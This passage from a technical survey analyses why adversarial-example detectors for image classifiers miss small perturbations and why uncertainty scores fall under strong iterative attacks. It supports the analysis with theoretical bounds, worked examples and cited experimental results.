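Schnell (2026) states in *Who Wrote This?* that with equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, the smallest possible average error is ½(1 − TV). Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other but doesn't change the overlap between clean and attacked scores.

A score can also lose information that the input contained. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, note that applying the same function to two random quantities can't increase the total variation distance between them. Clean and attacked scores are therefore at most as far apart as the inputs, and often much closer. On the plateau in the model, the distance between the scores is about 0.20. The best threshold, τ = 0.25, catches 60% of attacks and rejects 40% of clean inputs, and no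 other threshold on that score gives a wider gap between the two rates. A different score computed from the same images might, so a flat curve alone doesn't prove that the attack is undetectable.

### Why a small ε can still be detectable

It is tempting to conclude that a tiny perturbation must leave the two distributions close together. In high dimensions this is often false, because many small changes add up for a detector just as they do for a classifier. For two normal distributions with the same covariance Σ and with means that differ by v, Devroye and colleagues give an exact formula, which amounts to

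TV = 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, where Δ = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Suppose an image consists of d independent values, each with standard deviation 1, and the attacker adds the same pattern of +ε and −ε to every image. Then Δ = ε√d. With ε = 0.05, the distance is 0.02 for a single value and 0.83 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, where Δ is 2.77. A detector that knew the pattern could catch 87% of the attacks on such images with 5% false positives, even though each value moves by only a twentieth of its standard deviation.

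The Σ⁻¹ in the formula gives extra weight to directions in which clean images hardly vary. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a faint checkerboard pattern may stand out even if the same amount of overall brightening wouldn't. If clean inputs don't vary at all in some direction, even a tiny shift in that direction makes the distance 1. As a crude example, if an attacker forgets to round the pixel values, a detector only has to check for fractions.

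### When the attacker sees the data first

The calculation above assumed one fixed pattern for all images. Real attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, which can make a large change undetectable. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, calculates how large a change can go undetected in a simple case. The data are n independent values from a standard normal distribution. The attacker sees the values and must then add either +a or −a to each. The tester knows a and must decide whether an attack took place.

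Smirnov writes the shift as a = c/√(ln n) and finds what happens as n grows:

- If c > π, about 3.14, there is a test that makes both error rates as small as the tester likes.
- If c < π/√2, about 2.22, the false positive rate and the miss rate add up to nearly 1 for every test. No test does appreciably better than rejecting inputs at random.

The result leaves the range between 2.22 and 3.14 open.

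Below the lower limit, the attacker evades detection by altering the data so that they still follow a standard normal distribution. Each value moves up or down at random, with probabilities that Smirnov chooses for each starting value to preserve that distribution. A value of 2, for instance, is far more likely to move down than up, and values moving up from below replace it. The attacker doesn't need to know the test, since no test can distinguish the altered data from clean data.

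The scheme has one flaw, which is that it occasionally requires a value to stay where it is. For a small a, the probability of this is approximately

(4/π) · exp(−π²/2a²)

for each value. With 3,072 values and a = 0.6, it is about 1.4 in a million, so the scheme works without a hitch on 99.6% of samples. By Smirnov's argument, no detector can then have a detection rate more than half a percentage point above its false positive rate.

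The same shifts would be obvious if the attacker had to choose the signs before seeing the data. The tester could add up the squares of all the values, which for clean data average a total of 3,072 with a standard deviation of 78. The shifts would add about 1,106 to that total. Smirnov shows that shifts chosen in advance are detectable as long as the shift size a shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/4), which is far smaller than 1/√(ln n).

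An attacker can hide larger shifts by leaving some values unchanged. At a = 1, leaving slightly more than 0.9% of the values unchanged is enough to defeat every test when n is large. At a = 2, the attacker must leave about 37% unchanged.

Huang (2026), in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, gives a simple test that works once the shifts are large enough. With the sign arranged so that higher means more suspicious, the score is

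s(x) = −Σ cos(πxᵢ/a)

and the threshold is zero. Adding or subtracting a reverses the sign of every cosine, so the attack reverses the sign of the whole score, whichever signs the attacker chose. For 3,072 values and a = 1.3, Huang's bound puts both error rates below 1.2%. Every detector for this problem is therefore almost useless at a = 0.6, while a good one is almost perfect at 1.3. Here the late rise is a property of the problem and no better score could remove it.

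The effect is even stronger if the attacker may choose any change of a given ℓ2 size. Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin (2024), in *Can we spot a fake?*, consider an attacker who replaces the data X with −X. A standard normal sample of n values has a length of about √n, so flipping its sign moves it about 2√n, or 111 for n = 3,072. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the flipped data have the same distribution as the original and the total variation distance is zero. Reliable detection becomes possible only for changes larger than about 2√n, which make the altered data abnormally long.

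None of these models includes a classifier, so the attacker only has to change the data. A real attacker also has to make a classifier give a wrong answer, which rules out many possible changes and may make the rest easier to detect. Turning a photograph of a frog into its negative would also change it far too much to fit the usual definition of an adversarial example.

The limits also depend on the shape of the clean data. Huang considers independent values from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. An attacker who shifts every value has trouble reproducing that peak, and shifts of order n^(−1/4) are already large enough to detect. Image pixels are neither normally distributed nor independent, so Smirnov's constants can't be converted into a budget in pixel steps.

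## Why do detectors catch large perturbations and miss small ones?

A trained detector learns to separate clean images from the attacked images in its training set. If those attacks all used a large budget ε, the detector often gives images with smaller perturbations the same low scores as clean images. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) reported an early and extreme case in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*. They trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images and FGSM attacks at ε = 0.03, then tested it at four budgets.

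| Budget ε | In steps out of 255 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.30% |
| 0.03 (used in training) | 7.7 | 99.97% |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 100% |

The detector rejected 0.04% of clean images, and it rejected attacks at ε = 0.01 at almost the same rate. Gong and colleagues got similar results on MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

The paper doesn't report how often the attack at 0.01 fooled the classifier. It reports that the classifier's accuracy fell from 82.8% on clean images to 15.0% on attacked ones, but doesn't give the perturbation budget for that figure. AutoAttack fools undefended CIFAR-10 networks on more than 90% of images at 2/255, but FGSM is a much weaker attack. The 99.7% of attacks that the detector missed is therefore only an upper limit on the share that fooled the classifier undetected.

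In all the experiments, the detection rate was close to either 0 or 1. This is probably because FGSM always uses the full budget ε, so every image receives nearly the same amount of noise. As ε grows, the scores of all the images cross the detection threshold at about the same ε.

### Training at one budget and testing at another

Metzen and colleagues tested this more systematically. Their 32-layer classifier correctly labeled 91.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images. They froze its weights and attached their detector to one of its middle layers, so the detector worked from the classifier's internal features rather than the pixels. They trained the detector on 45,000 clean images and an adversarial version of each, made with an oblivious attack.

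The budgets were small. The ℓ∞ attacks could change each value by at most 1 to 4 pixel-value steps. The ℓ2 attacks had budgets of 20 to 80 on the same scale, or between 0.4 and 1.4 steps per value if the change is spread evenly. Detectability, the detector's accuracy on a half-clean, half-attacked test set, was above 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 10%.

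Those figures are for detectors tested on the kind of attack they were trained on. Metzen and colleagues also tested each detector at values of ε other than the one it was trained on. Detectors trained at a small ε worked reasonably well at larger ones, but those trained at a large ε did poorly at a small one. They found roughly the same on photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

Changing the attack method had a similar effect on the ImageNet photographs. A detector trained on FGSM reached 89% accuracy against FGSM but only 61% against the ℓ2 version of DeepFool, which makes changes just large enough to alter the classifier's answer. A detector trained on DeepFool reached 85% against it and 84% against FGSM. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool did not transfer well to other attacks, so training on the smallest perturbations isn't a reliable fix. Training on several perturbation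 budgets at once might also help.

### Where the boundary falls

A simple detector might reduce each image to one number, u, that measures how much of the attack's typical trace the image contains. If u has the same spread for clean and attacked images, the detector's boundary will be halfway between the clean average, which is near 0, and the average for the training attacks. This is also where the designer in the earlier example put τ. The detector will therefore usually miss an attack that leaves less than half the trace of the training attacks.

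Training does not push this boundary closer to the clean images. The training set contains no small attacks, so training does not penalize the detector for missing them, and a closer boundary would reject more clean images. Training at a small ε puts the boundary close to the clean images, and it carries over to larger ε because a larger perturbation usually ends up further beyond that boundary.

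The value of ε below which a detector misses most attacks depends on how the trace u grows with ε. A detector trained at ε = 8/255 will miss most attacks below 4/255 if u is proportional to ε, and below about 5.7/255 if u is proportional to ε².

The results of Gong and colleagues fit a trace proportional to ε² better than one proportional to ε. If u follows a normal distribution for both clean and attacked images, a false positive rate of 0.04% puts the boundary 3.35 standard deviations above the clean mean. A miss rate of 0.03% puts the mean for attacks at ε = 0.03 another 3.43 above the boundary, or 6.78 above the clean mean. At ε = 0.01, the detector caught 0.3% of attacks. A trace proportional to ε would be a third as large there, or 2.26, and the detector would catch 14%. A trace proportional to ε² would be a ninth as large, or 0.75, and the detector would catch 0.5%.

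This is only suggestive, since it relies on the far tails of the normal distribution, but it would make sense for the score to grow with the square of the perturbation strength. FGSM computes a different pattern for every image, so the detector can't work by matching one fixed pattern. It may instead respond to something like the total amount of fine-grained noise, which is a sum of squares. Such a score barely changes while perturbations are small, then climbs quickly as they get larger.

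### When training at the small budget fails

Training a detector on larger attacks can make it better at catching small ones than training it on the small attacks themselves. In one of Metzen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a detector trained on an iterative ℓ2 attack at ε = 1200 reached 78% accuracy on the same attack at ε = 400, which is equivalent to changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by about one step. A detector trained at ε = 400 stayed at chance level, 50%. This result contradicts the boundary argument, which suggests that the best detector for small attacks is one trained on small attacks.

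The second detector's 78% accuracy shows that perturbations of this size are detectable, even though the first detector did no better than chance. At 78% accuracy, the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by 56 percentage points. By the limit given in the previous section, the total variation distance between clean and attacked images must be at least about 0.56, allowing for some sampling error with a test set of 500 photographs. Because the two detectors had the same architecture, the first could also have reached 78% on the small attacks, but training failed to find the weights for it.

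Metzen and colleagues suggest that the optimiser got stuck in a poor local optimum or on a plateau, where the training loss hardly changes. A simple linear detector shows why this is more likely at small budgets. When its weights are all zero, the average gradient is proportional to the difference between the mean features of attacked and clean images. If features shift in proportion to ε, that difference is a third as large at ε = 400 as at ε = 1200, while the ordinary variation between photographs stays the same. Larger attacks therefore give the optimiser a clearer signal, and what it learns from them still partly applies to smaller ones.

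A detector can miss small perturbations because its boundary is too far from the clean images, because training failed, or because the clean and attacked images overlap. A low detection rate alone doesn't show which of these is the cause. Training the same detector at several perturbation budgets and testing each version at all of them, as Metzen and colleagues did, at least helps to separate the first two causes from overlap.

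### How testing at one budget hides the problem

If a paper reports results only at a large ε, a reader can't see where detection begins to fail. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues object to the use of AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. They argue that such a strong perturbation is unrealistic because even simple detectors catch nearly all of the attacks.

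Their detectors examine spatial frequencies, as in the same group's earlier tests, either in the image or in the classifier's feature maps. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the feature-map detectors, using logistic regression. The false positive rates are calculated from the reported F1 scores and miss rates, given equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Budget ε | Attack success | Detection rate | False positive rate | Undetected success |
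|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 59.3% | 43.3% | 9.4% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 69.7% | 31.3% | 17.1% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 86.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 92.7% | 11.0% | 7.3% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

As the budget shrinks, the detector misses more attacks and rejects more clean images. Its results at small budgets would look even worse if the false positive rate were held at 5%. Assuming clean and attacked scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detection rate at 1/255 would then drop to about 26%, and undetected success would rise from 17% to about 42%. At 8/255, undetected success would be under 1%.

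Detectors miss small perturbations because the frequency features of clean and attacked images overlap more when the perturbation is small. Training on larger attacks would not explain these misses, because Lorenz and colleagues repeated the whole experiment at each perturbation budget, so they presumably trained and tested each detector on attacks of the same strength.

On ImageNet images reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, the attack still fooled the classifier about 98% of the time at 0.5/255, the smallest budget tested. The same kind of detector caught 75% of these attacks but also rejected 38% of clean images. The undetected success rate was 25%, higher than at any larger budget, and it might have been higher at an even smaller one. At 8/255, the detector caught every attack and rejected only about 1% of clean images.

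DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack were much harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, both fooled the classifier every time. The detector from the table caught 54% of the DeepFool attacks and 53% of the Carlini-Wagner ones. It also rejected 45% of clean images in each test, so it did little better than guessing.

Some detectors are trained without any attacks, and they show a similar pattern. *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) applies two tests to time series, mostly recordings of human movements and gestures. A Fourier test checks for changes in the overall frequencies, and a wavelet test checks for short, local disturbances. Both tests learn what is normal from clean series and flag any series whose deviation exceeds a high percentile of the clean values.

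Their main experiments all use ε = 0.1, but they also report average detection rates at a smaller and a larger ε. The ranges below cover FGSM and three iterative attacks, including BIM.

| Test | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 54–58% | 82–84% | 83% |
| Wavelet | 43–45% | 90–93% | 99–100% |

The wavelet test misses more than half of the attacks at a budget of 0.01, which the results at 0.1 alone don't show. Kocal and colleagues don't report attack success at each budget, so it isn't clear how many of the missed attacks succeeded.

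The Fourier test's average levels off at 83.3%, or five sixths. The paper attributes this plateau mainly to one of its six datasets, BasicMotions. On that dataset the test flagged all of the clean recordings and, at ε = 0.1, none of those altered by five of the seven attacks in the main experiments. Stronger attacks could not improve detection there, because the test's baseline for a normal recording was wrong. The plateau is therefore a poor guide to the other five datasets, where the test must have caught nearly everything.

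*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), a paper on designing attacks, tests the recent detector EPS-AD on unfamiliar attacks made on other networks. EPS-AD's average AUC was 0.94 at 8/255 and 16/255 but notably lower at 4/255, which is one reason the paper uses 4/255 as its main perturbation budget.

### People as detectors

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how well people notice perturbations. They showed 330 participants recruited online 50 pictures of birds each, one at a time. The pictures were ten photographs, each shown clean and attacked at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. For each picture, participants had to say whether someone had altered it.

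Observers recognised more than 80% of the altered pictures at 8/255 and a majority at 4/255, but they almost always missed the smallest changes. Standard classifiers fail almost completely even at 1/255, where AutoAttack reduced one network's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15% and another's from 76.9% to 0.05%. An attacker who uses 8/255 against such a network gains almost no additional success and makes the change visible to most observers.

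Unlike ordinary observers, these participants knew that some pictures were altered, had seen examples at 8/255 and 1/255 beforehand, and saw the same photograph several times. People who weren't looking for changes would probably notice fewer of them.

### Scores that work better on small perturbations

Two detection scores computed from the same network can work best at opposite ends of the ε range. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that combines two measures of inconsistency between a classifier's layers. On CIFAR-10, as ε grew from 0.01 to 0.1, the AUC of one measure generally rose while that of the other often fell. The combined score changed more smoothly than either. The pattern depended on the attack, and the detectors in this test had less training than usual.

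A detector can also look for inputs close to the boundary between two classes, where an attack with a small budget has to end up. *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) does this to address a weakness in a detector based on unusual activity in the classifier's late layers. Attacks that made the classifier very confident in the wrong answer produced more abnormal activity and were easier to catch. DeepFool attacks were sometimes hard to catch because they stop as soon as the answer changes. Stopping there also leaves the classifier unsure, so *SafetyNet* adds a rule that rejects an image if the second most likely class has more than a quarter of the probability of the first. On CIFAR-10, this rule rejects 7.2% of clean images.

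*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) extends this idea by combining the classifier's margin, the lead of the top class over the others, with a limit on how fast the outputs can change as the input moves. Its two detectors caught all the attacks on MNIST over a range of ℓ2 budgets up to 3.0. However, the false positive rate rose from below 3% for budgets up to 0.2 to about 17% at 1.0 and 80% at 3.0, because a larger budget widens the zone around the decision boundary, which then contains more clean images. Unlike detectors that miss small perturbations, such a detector can miss an attacker whose budget is larger than the one it was set up for.

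### Weak attacks also fool the classifier less often

Missing a small perturbation does no harm if the classifier still gives the right answer. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann make this point in defence of their detector in *The Odds are Odd* (2019). They expected weaker attacks to be harder to detect but also less effective, and measured whether the two effects offset each other.

Their detector, like the medical-scan detector of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, adds random noise to an input and looks for a shift back towards the original class. It averages the shift in the logits over many noisy copies. If the average shift towards another class exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the image, and the system can replace the classifier's answer with that class.

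Roth and colleagues varied the strength of a PGD attack on CIFAR-10 in two ways. They changed ε, and they kept each pixel change in a finished perturbation with probability q, setting the others to zero. As the attack grew stronger, the classifier's own accuracy fell steadily, but the detection rate rose fast enough for the corrected answers to make up for the classifier's errors over the whole range they tested.

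In their standard setting, at 8/255, the attack reduced the accuracy of a seven-layer network from 93.8% to 3.9%. The detector caught 95.0% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.8%, and correction raised accuracy on the attacked images to 89.5%. The 10.5% that were still misclassified include images that the system flagged but corrected wrongly, so the share of attacks that succeeded undetected was probably smaller.

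How quickly must detection rise for this to work? Let a(ε) be the attack success rate and d(ε) the share of successful attacks that the detector catches. The undetected success rate is a(1 − d), so keeping it at or below a tolerated level u requires

d(ε) ≥ 1 − u/a(ε)

For u = 10%, a detector may miss every attack as long as the attack succeeds on no more than 10% of images. It must catch half of the successful attacks when the attack success rate reaches 20%, 80% when it reaches 50%, and 90% when it reaches 100%. The detector of Lorenz and colleagues needed to catch 82% on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 but caught 70%. On ImageNet at 0.5/255, it needed to catch 90% but caught 75%. The detector of Gong and colleagues would fail at ε = 0.01 if FGSM fooled the classifier on even slightly more than 10% of images.

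The score used by Roth and colleagues is more likely to be high by the time an attack changes the classifier's answer, because it measures the perturbation's effect on the classifier rather than the perturbation's size. An attack changes the answer by pushing the network's internal features towards the wrong class, and the detector responds when added noise partly reverses that push. A perturbation too weak to move the features far is hard to detect, but it is also unlikely to change the answer. A score based on the amount of noise in an image has no such link to the classifier, so it may still be low when the classifier starts to fail.

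The balance also depends on the attack. Roth and colleagues used oblivious PGD attacks in the strength experiment. Against an ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack, their detector caught 91.6% with 4.8% false positives, and the corrected accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 92.9% for an ℓ2 version of PGD. Detection fell further when the attacker knew about the defence. Their curves average over images at each strength, so they don't cover an attacker who picks the best strength for each image.

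A more robust classifier makes the condition easier to meet because attacks need larger perturbations to succeed as often. Redgrave and Czajka trained one of their bird classifiers on attacked images as well as clean ones. With one version of this training, its accuracy was 60.7% on clean pictures, 51.4% at 1/255, 26.7% at 4/255 and 7.8% at 8/255. At 1/255, the attack succeeded on about 15% of the pictures the classifier originally got right, compared with nearly all of them for the standard network. To limit undetected successes to 10% of those pictures, a detector would then need to catch only about 35% of successful attacks at 1/255, instead of 90%. However, the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures was 16 percentage points lower than the standard network's.

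## Why do uncertainty scores rise and then fall as perturbations grow?

An uncertainty score is high when an input lies close to the boundary between two classes. A growing perturbation moves the input towards that boundary, so the score rises. If the perturbation then pushes the input further into the wrong class, the classifier becomes confident again and the score drops, sometimes below its level for the clean image. An uncertainty detector can therefore miss strong attacks as well as the weak ones that most detectors in the previous section missed.

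### Three measures of uncertainty

The usual measures compare T passes of the same input through the classifier with dropout switched on, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. Let pₜ(c) be the probability that pass t gives to class c, and let p̄(c) be the average over all passes. Predictive entropy measures how evenly this average spreads over the classes:

H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄(c) ln p̄(c)

Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes, which leaves only the part that comes from disagreement between them:

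I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Dropout variance measures the same disagreement more directly, averaged over the C classes:

V = (1/C) Σ_c (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ(c) − p̄(c))²

Suppose there are two classes, frog and bird, and every pass gives each of them 50%. The entropy is at its maximum, ln 2 or 0.69, but the mutual information and the variance are both zero because every pass gives the same probabilities. If half the passes instead give frog 99% and the other half give bird 99%, the average is still 50%, so the entropy is still 0.69, but the mutual information is now 0.64 and the variance 0.24.

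Aleatoric uncertainty comes from an ambiguous input, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. Entropy includes both. Mutual information and variance are meant to isolate the epistemic part, which should be high for an attacked image if the image is unlike anything in the training data.

### A two-class example

In a made-up example, a classifier is 99% sure that a clean picture shows a frog, and an attack raises the logit for "bird" relative to "frog" by the same amount with each step of ε.

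| Budget ε | Probability of "bird" | Classifier's answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean image) | 1% | frog | 0.06 |
| 2/255 | 9% | frog | 0.31 |
| 4/255 | 50% | tie | 0.69 |
| 6/255 | 91% | bird | 0.31 |
| 8/255 | 99% | bird | 0.06 |
| 12/255 | 99.99% | bird | 0.001 |

With a threshold τ of 0.25, the detector rejects the picture at 2/255, even though the classifier is still right, and accepts it at 8/255, when the classifier is wrong. At 12/255 the attacked picture has a lower uncertainty score than the clean one. The attacker needs a perturbation of just over 4/255 to fool the classifier and about 6.3/255 to also avoid detection. At 6.3/255 the bird logit leads by 2.6, so a Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 3 would also evade the detector.

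The problem remains with dropout. If each pass shifts the bird logit's lead by a small random amount, the bird probability p changes by about p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is 0.25 at the boundary and 0.0099 when p is 99%. The same variation in the logits therefore produces about 25 times less spread in the probabilities, which makes the variance about 640 times smaller and mutual information about 25 times smaller. To keep either score up as the attack went deeper, the logits would have to vary far more between passes.

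### The fall on MNIST

Tuna and colleagues first followed a single image under BIM. Its epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty and entropy were near their maximum at the ε where the classifier began to misclassify the image, then fell as the classifier grew more confident in the wrong class. Their epistemic score is the dropout variance V, and their aleatoric score is the average of pₜ(c)(1 − pₜ(c)) over passes and classes. For each class the two sum to p̄(c)(1 − p̄(c)), so both must approach zero as the averaged prediction approaches certainty.

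They then measured AUCs on whole test sets, attacking only images that the classifier originally got right. The table gives their MNIST results.

| Attack | Epistemic, ε = 0.12 | Epistemic, ε = 0.30 | Entropy, ε = 0.12 | Entropy, ε = 0.30 | Closeness, ε = 0.12 | Closeness, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| PGD | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
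| FGSM | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| DeepFool | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

If clean and attacked scores followed bell curves of equal width, the drop in AUC from 0.93 to 0.60 would cut the detection rate from about 67% to 10% at a 5% false positive rate. The AUC also fell on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, but by less. As ε rose from 0.03 to 0.12, the AUC of the epistemic score fell from 0.77 to 0.69 against BIM and from 0.78 to 0.71 against PGD.

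The closeness score in the last two columns shows the opposite trend. It is the probability that a second, smaller network gives to the classifier's answer, and a low probability counts as suspicious. The second network takes only the classifier's last hidden layer as input. Tuna and colleagues trained it to predict the true class of clean, noisy and BIM-attacked images. At a small ε many attacks fail, so the two networks predict the same class and the attacked image looks clean. At a large ε the classifier is wrong, but the second network often still predicts the original class. However, its training included BIM attacks at ε = 0.2, between the two budgets in the table, so its 0.98 against BIM partly reflects training on the same attack.

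All these attacks were oblivious. The AUCs compare attacked images with both their clean originals and copies with random noise of a similar size, all counted as harmless. Stronger noise could lower the AUC by itself, by making the noisy copies more uncertain. But this can't explain most of the drop, because the epistemic score held up against FGSM, where the harmless copies had much the same noise.

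### Why iterated attacks differ

FGSM takes a single step and can't adjust it afterward, so many of its images end up short of the boundary or only slightly beyond it. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0, the usual default, end just past the boundary, where uncertainty is highest. A larger budget lets these two attacks succeed on more images but doesn't move the earlier successes farther past the boundary.

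BIM and PGD keep raising the loss after the predicted class has changed, and Tuna and colleagues deliberately used the version of BIM that runs through all its iterations. The loss grows as the probability of the true class shrinks. With two classes, this pushes the probability of the wrong class towards 1. With ten, the attack could in principle spread the probability over the nine wrong classes, leaving an entropy of up to ln 9, or about 2.2. The drop in uncertainty on MNIST suggests that one wrong class usually gets most of the probability.

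On CIFAR-10, the uncertainty AUCs rose between ε = 0.02 and 0.04, even against iterated attacks. The epistemic score rose from 0.82 to 0.89 against BIM and from 0.77 to 0.89 against PGD, while entropy reached 0.95 and 0.94, respectively. This would suggest that the attacks had not yet passed the peak in uncertainty, which is hard to believe because ε = 0.02 is about 5 pixel steps and AutoAttack can fool most undefended CIFAR-10 networks with only 2. DeepFool should also produce more uncertain images than BIM, yet at ε = 0.04 entropy had a lower AUC against DeepFool, at 0.88.

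The AUCs could also reflect unusually low uncertainty in attacked images. Tuna and colleagues built their detector with logistic regression, which can learn to treat either high or low values as signs of an attack, and they may have fitted it to each score separately. The direction may have changed between two attacks on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.12. The ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty had an AUC of 0.33 against BIM and 0.69 against PGD, almost equally far from 0.5 on opposite sides, although the two attacks gave nearly the same AUC for every other score. If the direction also flipped on CIFAR-10, the apparent rise there is actually a fall in uncertainty, large enough that attacked images look more certain than clean ones.

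### When attacked images look more certain than clean ones

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, found this kind of reversal on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network pre-trained on ImageNet, added a dropout layer and a new final layer, and ran 20 passes per image. As in the MNIST tests, they counted noisy images as harmless. Their attacks included BIM and a version of it with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. They used ℓ∞ budgets of 5 and 10, presumably in pixel steps.

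| Attack and budget | Attack success | AUC of entropy | AUC of mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, ε = 5 | 90.0% | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| BIM, ε = 10 | 91.7% | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| BIM with momentum, ε = 5 | 91.7% | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| BIM with momentum, ε = 10 | 90.7% | 0.053 | 0.661 |
| One-step gradient attack, ε = 5 | 56.3% | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| One-step gradient attack, ε = 10 | 54.7% | 0.480 | 0.529 |

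Under both versions of BIM, attacked images nearly always had lower entropy than harmless ones. With only two classes, the attack behaves much as in the frog example, and by ε = 5 it has already pushed images far past the peak. Smith and Gal also note that the dataset seems to contain many images that are ambiguous to the network, so the harmless images start with high entropy.

A defender could reverse the rule and reject images with unusually low entropy, which would give an AUC of 0.93 against BIM at ε = 5. But images from an attacker who stopped nearer the decision boundary would then pass easily. Rejecting both very high and very low entropy would still leave two ranges of perturbation size, one on each side of the peak, where attacked images have ordinary scores.

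Mutual information did better than entropy here, but it wasn't a strong detector. Its AUC was 0.733 on successful BIM attacks at ε = 5. If clean and adversarial scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with that AUC would catch about 22% of the successful attacks at a 5% false positive rate, so about 70% of all attacks would succeed undetected. Doubling the perturbation budget hardly changed the AUC, so both budgets lie on a plateau.

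### What mutual information can and can't detect

Mutual information can help because it separates unfamiliar images from merely ambiguous ones. Smith and Gal showed this with images halfway between pairs of MNIST digits. Blending the pixels directly gave an unnatural overlay of two digits, while interpolating in the compressed space of an autoencoder gave something closer to a real but ambiguous digit. Entropy was high for both, but mutual information peaked for the pixel blends and stayed roughly constant for the plausible digits. A detector based on mutual information therefore wouldn't reject a clean but badly written 1 that might be a 7.

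It can't stay high when an attack makes the averaged answer very confident, though. The average entropy of the individual passes can't be negative, so the definition gives

0 ≤ I ≤ H(p̄)

and a low entropy forces a low mutual information. Dropout variance should behave similarly, since Smith and Gal show that it is proportional to the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information. This also helps to explain why earlier detectors based on variance had some success.

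A more basic weakness of dropout is that it can report low uncertainty on images unlike any in the training data. Smith and Gal used an autoencoder to arrange digit images on a two-dimensional map, then measured the classifier's uncertainty across the map, including places far from any training image. They found "holes", regions where the autoencoder produced nonsense but the classifier classified it with high confidence, in one case as a 2. They attribute this to the dropout passes all being slight variations on one trained network, which tend to make the same mistakes. When they pooled the passes of several dropout networks trained from different starting points, some of the holes disappeared.

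### Measuring disagreement with other networks

If the score comes partly from networks that the attacker didn't target, a confident wrong answer from the target can increase disagreement among the networks. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, 2024) compared a wide range of scores using ensembles of ten separately trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a reduced version of ImageNet. They attacked one network in each ensemble at ε = 8/255 and kept only images that this network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards.

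With the same budget ε, FGSM raised the attacked network's entropy above its clean level, and PGD lowered it below that level. Entropy therefore did worse than chance as a detector score against PGD. The difference shows that an image's position on the curve depends on how far the attack has pushed it past the decision boundary, which ε alone doesn't determine.

Under PGD, the entropy of the ensemble's averaged answer was slightly higher for attacked images than for clean ones, presumably because the attack didn't fool all the other networks as thoroughly. Epistemic scores, which measure disagreement between the networks, worked best. Under FGSM, the entropy of the averaged answer worked better than the epistemic scores. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore can't tell which of these scores will work best.

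Schweighofer and colleagues also tried treating low uncertainty as suspicious, and the attacked network's own entropy then became the best score against PGD. They don't offer this as a defence, since an attacker could add a constraint that keeps the entropy near its original value. They tested only one budget, so their results don't show how the scores change with ε.

### Evidential networks

Evidential networks try to express uncertainty in a single pass. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) replace the usual class probabilities with an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each of K classes. The probability of a class and the overall uncertainty are

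p̂ₖ = (eₖ + 1)/S and u = K/S, where S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1)

With ten classes and no evidence, u is 1. With 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, S is 50 and u is 0.2. Training rewards evidence for the right class and penalises evidence for wrong ones, so the network should produce little evidence for any class when it can't classify an image.

Sensoy and colleagues plotted accuracy and entropy against ε for FGSM attacks on MNIST and on five classes of CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a dropout network kept the highest accuracy under attack, but its predictions were overconfident throughout, even when wrong. The evidential network lost more accuracy but assigned very high uncertainty to its wrong predictions. On CIFAR-10, it again assigned more uncertainty to its wrong predictions than the other networks did.

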